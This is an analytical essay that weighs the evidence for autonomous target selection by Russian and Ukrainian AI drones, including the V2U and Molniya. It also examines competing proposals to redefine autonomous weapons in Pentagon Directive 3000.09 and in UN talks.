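Bondar thinks training explains more of Russia's progress than hardware does. Here too, volunteers started before the defence ministry. Project Archangel, founded by an entrepreneur in 2022, opened drone schools in about 20 Russian cities and in occupied Ukraine, with courses of two to three months. The ministry set up its own centre, Rubicon, in August 2024. Rubicon is both an elite drone unit and a school, and its pilots fight, then travel along the front to teach other units. Russia created a separate branch for unmanned systems in 2025, and a state youth organisation now teaches schoolchildren to fly drones.

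Ukrainian units reported that Russian drone tactics changed abruptly once Rubicon appeared. Its pilots began targeting the antennas and satellite terminals that Ukrainian drones depend on. This supports Bondar's argument, but Rubicon also absorbed some of the best existing volunteer units, so good teaching is only one possible reason for its success. Training elsewhere could be poor, and some contract soldiers had three weeks of it in total before combat.

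Bondar traced the hardware through a database in which Ukrainian military intelligence lists foreign parts from captured or destroyed Russian weapons. She picked out 705 drone components relevant to AI, of which 465 were processors, 122 memory units and 118 sensors. Companies headquartered in the United States made about 57 percent of the processors, 69 percent of the memory units and 38 percent of the sensors, or roughly 56 percent of all the components. Chinese companies made less than 9 percent.

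Bondar counts each part by where its maker has its headquarters, so these figures do not mean that American firms supply Russia. Nor do they mean that China matters little, since in the same report she describes it as the main channel through which restricted chips reach Russia. The "relevant to AI" category is also loose, because it includes every processor that could in theory run AI software, as well as motion sensors that ordinary drones need to fly level. The count therefore shows how much Russian drones depend on Western electronics, but not how many of them use AI.

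### Is the V2U fully autonomous?

Bondar's boldest claim is about the V2U, a small propeller-driven drone that carries up to three kilograms of explosive. In her key findings, she writes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system in combat and keeps developing it "despite resulting civilian casualties". In the introduction, she omits "likely" and writes that the war has revealed fully autonomous weapons.

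Ukrainian military intelligence said in June 2025 that the drone could search for and select targets by itself. At that time it also had a mobile data link. According to Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine*, an operator could use the link to fly the drone by camera, like an FPV drone, and attack a target manually.

The best evidence for autonomy is that later drones had no communication link. Bondar writes that V2Us intercepted in June and July 2025 had modems and that those from October and November had none. The change probably came shortly before October, since the Ukrainian news stories collected in OECD's *Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in Ukraine* (2025) describe drones without any link from 23 September. The stories quote Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who works closely with the Ukrainian military, who says in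 Mezha's *Enemy AI drone V2U now able to operate completely without communication* that at least three such drones have turned up and concludes that the V2U is now fully autonomous.

If a drone has no link, nobody can steer it or approve its target in flight, but this does not prove that the drone chooses the target. It might fly to coordinates its crew entered before launch, as many missiles do. It also might not be attacking, since one version of the V2U only takes pictures and lands by parachute. Mezha does not say whether the three drones carried warheads.

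The onboard computer, a small Nvidia model, is also inconclusive evidence. It is powerful enough to recognise targets, but the V2U probably also needs it to navigate by stored images, as Ukraine's long-range drones do. American Tomahawk missiles already navigated this way in the 1980s, as noted in *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a November 2026 study of Russia's autonomous long-range weapons by Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN.

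Bondar's report that the V2U runs a neural network trained to detect objects is stronger evidence that the drone selects its own targets. Such a network can help a pilot lock onto a target, but an armed drone with no link to an operator has no one to help. If investigators found a warhead, a trained network and no modem in the same drone, they could reasonably conclude that it selects its own targets. Bondar does not show that they found all three together.

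She also argues that V2Us act as a group, but the evidence for this is weaker. She writes that in May 2025 seven of them left a planned mission after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled and then attacked together. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) traces the story to Beskrestnov, who described drones diving at cars and people near a market in the village of Velykyi Burluk. The attack came months before the first reports of drones without modems, so operators could have directed it. People on the ground also could not have known what mission the Russians had planned, or whether the drones had abandoned it.

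Beskrestnov also suggested that the drones recognise one another by the colours painted on their wings. Bondar adopts the idea and admits that it is an inference, but she doesn't repeat that caution when she writes that the drones fly at different heights to keep one another in view, and that they scatter and regroup if one is shot down. The paint might only help the launch crews tell the drones apart.

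The evidence of civilian harm also comes largely from Beskrestnov. Bondar gives no casualty figures, and Calibre Defence calls the attack on the village an "attempted strike". The OECD page classifies the attack as an incident that harmed people, but an AI program wrote that assessment from news reports of what Beskrestnov had said. If the attack happened as he described, the software may have mistaken civilians for soldiers. Long War Journal suggests that the developers may instead have taught it to treat civilian vehicles as targets because both armies use them.

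"Likely" is therefore a fair word for armed V2Us since the autumn of 2025, but not for the drones at Velykyi Burluk. Stepanenko found in June 2025 that such drones generally still needed an operator, but that was before the modems disappeared, so the finding does not settle the matter.

CSIS has not described the V2U consistently since then. Its June 2026 brief says that "no one has fielded true end-to-end edge autonomy" and that Russia has come closest, with its "fully autonomous V2U". It later says Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems and "learning from every engagement". The V2U can be fully autonomous without having end-to-end autonomy if "end-to-end" means that a drone receives only a goal and works out everything else, including its route. A V2U that follows a preset route and then picks a target would not meet that definition, but it would still be an autonomous weapon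 under the American directive. The brief doesn't explain how the two terms differ. The claim about learning is also doubtful for the V2U, because one that has no modem and blows itself up sends nothing back to its developers.

### The Zaporizhzhia strike and later findings

Stronger evidence of target selection came from a different drone, a Molniya that exploded near a gas station in the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 and killed three civilians. Kramer reported on the strike for The New York Times that August in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*. Investigators found an Nvidia computer in the wreckage, and its object-recognition code was unencrypted and still readable, according to Katola (2026) in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*. The Ukrainian technology site dev.ua reports that the computer's memory held images of the terrain and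 templates of the objects the software was trained to recognise, including propane tanks. Investigators could therefore see which objects the drone was programmed to find, whereas Bondar cites no such list for the V2U.

Citing the Times report, The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) says that operators directed the drone to the gas station and the software picked the target in the final stretch, so "guided entirely by AI" is an exaggeration. Whether the drone was an autonomous weapon in the American sense depends on whether its crew had already chosen the target. If they meant to hit the gas station, the software only decided where to aim, but if they sent the drone there to hit anything that matched a template, the software selected the target.

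In April, Bondar described Molniya as unable to classify objects, but the strike suggests that at least one version could by July.

*Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that experts believed the three deaths were the first Russia had caused without a human in the loop. That is compatible with Bondar's claim only if the V2U had killed nobody while acting on its own. *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone* (Dubow, 2026) suggests that Russia may never before have used a drone that attacked entirely on the decisions of its onboard AI, which would mean that Bondar is wrong about the V2U.

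By November, Militarnyi's *NVIDIA Modules Used in Multiple Types of Russian AI-Powered Drones and Missiles* (2026) had reported the same family of Nvidia computers in several types of Russian strike weapon. Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN state as fact that Russian drones and missiles can lock onto targets automatically and keep homing after they lose contact with an operator. They rely on Ukrainian intelligence for the claim that some can also search for and choose their targets.

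## The argument since June 2026 over what counts as an autonomous weapon

On 5 June 2026 President Trump issued a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, ordering the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and to review it every year afterwards. His main aim, Weaver reported in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (2026), was for the armed forces and security agencies to adopt AI faster. Bondar and Mande, in a CSIS brief from the same month, welcomed the order but argued that the update would matter only if it changed the definition of an autonomous weapon system. They want the term to cover command software as well as drones and missiles.

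CSIS had published more modest advice before the 2023 revision. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* described a broad rewrite of the policy as unnecessary, though it noted that the Pentagon was using new terms, such as "AI-enabled autonomous systems", without defining them.

### From the drone to the software that directs it

Bondar and Mande start from the directive's test, which is whether a system can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The test does not require the system to fly or explode, but they say people still apply it only to systems that do.

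They then divide autonomy into two layers. In the first, software on board the drone recognises targets and steers. The second, the orchestration layer, combines sensor data, keeps friendly aircraft apart and assigns tasks across hundreds or thousands of drones. They expect it will "soon" choose what to strike and when, without a person in the loop. A drone with no intelligence of its own would then carry out a decision made by software elsewhere, and a rule that applied only to the drone would not cover that decision.

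CSIS therefore proposes a definition that covers any agent "capable of selecting and engaging targets without further intervention by a human operator", whether the agent is inside a munition or is the software that commands one. Bondar and Mande find support in NSPM-11, which requires that people be able to monitor and correct AI systems, whether or not those systems are munitions. But NSPM-11 also weakens their case a little, because under it the government can impose such duties on software without calling it a weapon.

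Much of the argument depends on the word "soon", for which the brief has little evidence. Bondar and Mande point to orchestration software already in use in Ukraine and Russia, but this software helps people run a drone war and is some way from choosing the targets itself. In Delta, a commander decides whether to strike, and Russia's Glaz/Groza calculates the aim for a target that a person has marked.

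### One target, struck three ways

Suppose software at a brigade headquarters analyses video from a dozen reconnaissance drones. It detects an armoured vehicle, ranks it above the other possible targets and assigns it to a strike drone. The strike drone cannot recognise anything and only follows radio commands.

| How the strike happens | Present directive | Proposed definition |
|---|---|---|
| Software flies the drone into the vehicle, and nobody approves | Autonomous, if the software and the drone count as one weapon system | Autonomous, and the software is itself a weapon system |
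| Software flies the drone after a commander approves the target | Semi-autonomous, because a person selected the target | Not autonomous, unless the software could also strike with the approval step switched off |
| Software assigns the vehicle to a human pilot, who flies the drone | Not autonomous | Not autonomous, because the pilot engages the target |

The unapproved strike is the strongest example in favor of the proposal, because anyone who examined only the drone would see an ordinary remote-controlled aircraft. Yet the current wording probably covers the strike too, since a drone cannot be semi-autonomous if software rather than a person selected its target. The new definition would remove any doubt and let reviewers examine the software once instead of every drone it might command.

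Whether a weapon counts as autonomous when a human approves the strike depends on the word "capable". Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril. It can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision to attack. The Altius is therefore autonomous if classified by what it can do, but semi-autonomous if classified by how it is used. Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive* makes the same complaint about the Pentagon's existing definitions, since many weapons fit more than one of them depending on their mode. The CSIS wording does not solve this problem, which may matter more for software because changing one setting can remove the approval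 step.

Bondar and Mande then go well beyond their own definition, writing that the directive would apply to any agent in the military "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". All three strikes fit that description, and so might a program that only schedules reconnaissance flights. Their narrower definition would change little about weapons as armies use them today, while the broader wording would cover most command software, including an American equivalent of Delta in which people approve every strike. Bondar and Mande don't say which should determine what the Pentagon reviews.

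Horowitz, who says in War on the Rocks that his former Pentagon office rewrote the directive for the 2023 edition, would leave such software out. In October, he and Lauren Kahn, another former Pentagon adviser, published *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* with the Council on Foreign Relations. They separate the decision to start an operation, the process of finding and choosing targets, and the use of a weapon against them. Some militaries use AI to recommend targets during the middle stage, and Horowitz and Kahn write that these tools "are not weapon systems" because people then decide whether to proceed.

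Horowitz and Kahn's reason for separating the choice of a target from the use of a weapon holds only while people decide. If software passed its choices straight to the drones, there would be no gap between the two, and that reason would no longer apply. So the two sides disagree less about the unapproved strike than it first seems. They clearly disagree about the other two, if Bondar and Mande mean the broad version.

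Just Security takes a position between them. It argues that the update should specify where AI planning tools belong, but also clear up an older problem that the CSIS definition doesn't address. Suppose a commander sends a swarm against a particular formation of tanks, and the tanks scatter during the 20 minutes before it arrives. The directive does not make clear whether the swarm may then hunt for them one by one, which would leave software to decide which tanks had belonged to the formation the commander chose.

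### The case against waiting

Bondar and Mande think the United States is good at buying drones but bad at connecting them. The army, navy, air force and marines are each building their own software on top of Maven or alongside it, while drone makers supply programs that work only with their own aircraft. Bondar and Mande see Maven as a tool for intelligence and targeting that does not plan missions or keep thousands of drones out of one another's way. Army units told CSIS that they still struggled with poorly matched versions of the tactical app on their Android devices.

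The brief recommends one orchestration layer for all the services. The government should own it, so that a company's chief executive can't withdraw it and allies have no reason to reject it over a particular vendor. Private firms should build it, and it should accept any approved drone, sensor or weapon, whoever makes it. Units should train with it from the first day. AI should do the sorting that people are too slow to do, and after each mission the military should study how the AI behaved and where it failed. The armed forces should begin experimenting with autonomy now, in their own exercises.

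Bondar and Mande defend this last recommendation by arguing that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture". They have a point, because soldiers learn what a system can do by using it, and an army that first tries its software in a war will make its beginner's mistakes there.

But the brief's evidence for urgency is Russia's progress, which rests largely on the V2U, and there are doubts about what that drone can do and what its makers can learn from it. It was also not clear that American caution would last indefinitely. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which the brief recommends should house the new software, had a budget of $225 million when the Pentagon set it up in late 2025. The request for fiscal year 2027 was about $54 billion, or 240 times as much.

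The remedy is also more cautious than the warning, because holding exercises in places the United States controls is a reason to test sooner but has little bearing on whether to field sooner. As Delta's own trials showed, such exercises are limited because software that works in them may not have faced serious jamming.

Bondar and Mande make their strongest claim when they compare the first country to build such software with the first to build a nuclear weapon, which held an advantage "for a generation". By their own account, Ukraine and Russia both already have orchestration software, and neither has gained such an advantage. An advantage that long also seems unlikely given how quickly Russian forces have adapted to Ukrainian innovations.

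The wider definition is also in tension with faster adoption. Coverage by the directive determines which systems need an extra formal review before development, as Lawfare explains, but does not itself ban or authorize them. The delay may be tolerable for a missile that changes every few years, but Delta's developers issued a release about every 12 days in 2022. If every release that affected targeting needed senior approval, American software could not develop in the way Bondar and Mande admire. If only the first release needed it, the review would soon be out of date. Bondar and Mande also recommend continuous testing, which might resolve this, but they do not explain how it would fit with the directive's approvals.

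### What a person's approval is worth

The definitions all treat human approval as the dividing line. *The Autonomous Conductor?*, which the Canadian peace research group Project Ploughshares published in spring 2026, before the CSIS brief, casts doubt on that line. Software that only recommends targets can still determine which ones a commander sees, in what order, and how long the commander has to consider them. The commander then remains formally in charge while the software shapes most of the decision. People under time pressure also tend to trust a machine's output, and Ploughshares cites researchers who describe a further bias towards acting when it would be better to wait.

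Ploughshares' strongest example comes from Gaza, where people reportedly approved some AI-generated targets in as little as 20 seconds and checked little more than whether the target was male. This counts as having a human in the loop under any of the usual definitions. Ploughshares agrees with CSIS that command software deserves more attention, but it is worried about software that keeps a person involved in the decision, which the narrow CSIS definition would leave out.

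Ploughshares also doubts the urgency, quoting Professor Zena Assaad on a "fabricated fear of falling behind". "Fabricated" is too strong a word for the fear in a country under attack. It is fairer to ask whether the fear is fabricated in the United States, which can choose how fast to move.

Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh, goes further and calls the human-in-the-loop idea "a nonsensical argument" in UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* (2026). He thinks operators almost always face pressure to defer to the machine. But people did notice when Ukrainian recognition software mistook a Ukrainian soldier for a Russian, so even weak human checking can be useful. Its value probably depends on how much time and information the person checking has.

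In *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, Amy McAuliffe (2026), a weapons specialist at the University of Notre Dame, warns that battlefield incentives may over time "completely push aside" human decisions about proportionate force and the protection of civilians. She does not think fully autonomous warfare has arrived, but considers it plausible that there will be hundreds or thousands of fully autonomous drones within a few years.

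Bondar's earlier finding that Ukraine kept people in charge mainly because of software errors gives some support to this forecast. An army has its own incentive to prevent errors that make drones attack friendly troops, but that incentive protects its own soldiers much better than it protects civilians on the enemy's side of the line.

The Ukrainian reply is that a country fighting for its existence can't risk refusing a useful weapon. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, founder of The Fourth Law, told NPR in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) that much greater capability gives "an asymmetric advantage", and that people have always decided whether to use a tool for good or ill. Despite his doubts, Hoskins says a state facing an existential threat "will use whatever means possible".

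This is convincing as a prediction, but it doesn't establish what Ukraine may lawfully do, and Hoskins expects such a state to clash with humanitarian law. The survival argument also supports some kinds of autonomy better than others. Software that completes an attack on a truck the pilot has chosen already overcomes much of the jamming. To justify letting the drone choose the truck, Ukraine would need to show a further benefit, such as striking targets beyond the range of any control link or letting one soldier operate many drones.

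Autonomy is easiest to justify in interceptors, the drones that destroy other drones, because their targets have no one aboard. Defense One (2026) reports that Ukraine and its partners are developing highly autonomous defences of this kind. Ukrainians disagree about other autonomous weapons, and President Zelenskyy has warned that AI could lead decisions on the battlefield as soon as 2027.

### Who chooses the targets of Ukraine's AI drones

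By 2026 Ukraine was using AI drones much more widely than Bondar's first studies had described. NPR reported in October that dozens of military units had the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, an FPV drone with The Fourth Law's guidance module. At a test site near Kyiv, a pilot flew one towards an old car moving along a dirt road, selected the car on his screen and let go of the control stick once the drone had locked on. The software flies the drone for up to the last 500 metres. Its neural network, trained on combat footage, recognises vehicles, tanks and flying objects, but the head of the test team said people select the target. The lock and the final approach are much like those Bondar saw in a demonstration for the March 2025 report.

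The manufacturer says the module makes a hit four times more likely, according to Defense One. That matches the top of the range CSIS gave in 2025, but the figure again comes from a company selling the product, and no published trial supports it.

Reports on the Hornet, an attack drone from the company Swift Beat, make stronger claims. In June an opinion article, The Straits Times' *The killing machines taking over men in Ukraine* (2026), described Hornets that had reportedly cut Russian supply routes near Mariupol "without human intervention". Trench Art's *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (2026) also describes autonomous drones attacking Russian supply lines and shows a Hornet about to hit a van. Together they make it likely that the Hornet was in regular use by the summer, but they do not establish whether a pilot or the drone chose the van. A drone that "locks on" may be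 following a target that a pilot has marked, as the Lupynis does, and a newspaper could easily describe the last part of such a flight as free of human intervention.

The one direct claim that Ukraine has used a fully autonomous weapon comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker. He told *New Scientist* that ten quadcopters with no link to their operators had attacked an area near Bakhmut about two years earlier. He said crews had programmed them before launch to strike whatever they found, and that other drones sent afterwards showed they had hit a couple of Russian soldiers and a truck. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) treats this as established, but UNITED24 Media notes that Kokhanovskyy's statements are the only evidence. If he is right, Ukraine had tried a fully autonomous weapon before Bondar reported in March 2025 that it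 had none in use. She could well have missed a single test, or her interviewees may have preferred not to mention it.

Ukraine's Ministry of Defence now forbids fully autonomous operation and requires a person to verify targets "in the final stages of interception", according to UNITED24 Media. Because the wording refers to "interception", the rule may not cover every strike drone. The same article says Ukraine has no official policy on deploying autonomous weapons, so the rule seems to be an internal instruction that the ministry could change quickly. On this evidence, people still chose the targets in most, and perhaps all, of Ukraine's regular AI drone strikes in 2026. The main exception is the Hornet, because nobody outside the programme can be sure whether people chose its targets.

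### New rules and a new command

The Pentagon's 90-day deadline passed on 3 September 2026. It is unclear whether the department met it, or what a revised directive says about command software. A Senate panel had approved rules by July, according to the title of the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). In October, Horowitz and Kahn complained that the Senate's draft defence bill contained dozens of pages of detailed regulation on autonomous weapons and AI, which they attributed to confusion over terms.

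The organisation for buying and using drones changed faster. In July Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth put unmanned systems under a single portfolio manager who reports directly to top leadership (Williams, *Under new management*, 2026). On 30 September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026) describes the command as a response to a purchasing system that can't keep up with the technology. Two months later an internal memo set near-term deadlines for establishing it (Vincent, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026).

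The new command resembles what Bondar and Mande wanted, but the order of events gives no reason to credit them with it. Hegseth had told Congress on 29 April that he would shortly announce a command for autonomous warfare, and the CSIS brief quotes him. NSPM-11 also came before the brief. The command could buy drones faster without adopting the shared software that was the brief's main request.

Governments at the UN in Geneva decided in November to start drafting international rules on autonomous weapons, after well over a decade of debate. No binding treaty existed when UNITED24 Media reviewed the subject in August, and the United States and Russia have both resisted one.

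Castellanos-Jankiewicz had urged the delegates to act because existing law governs human decisions and fits poorly when a machine picks the target. But the new talks may not cover the software used at headquarters. SIPRI, a Stockholm peace research institute, examined a working text from the UN expert group and found that it describes autonomous weapons narrowly, apparently excluding AI tools that only advise on targets. If the experts keep that description, target lists like those used in Gaza would remain outside the rules as long as a person approves each name.
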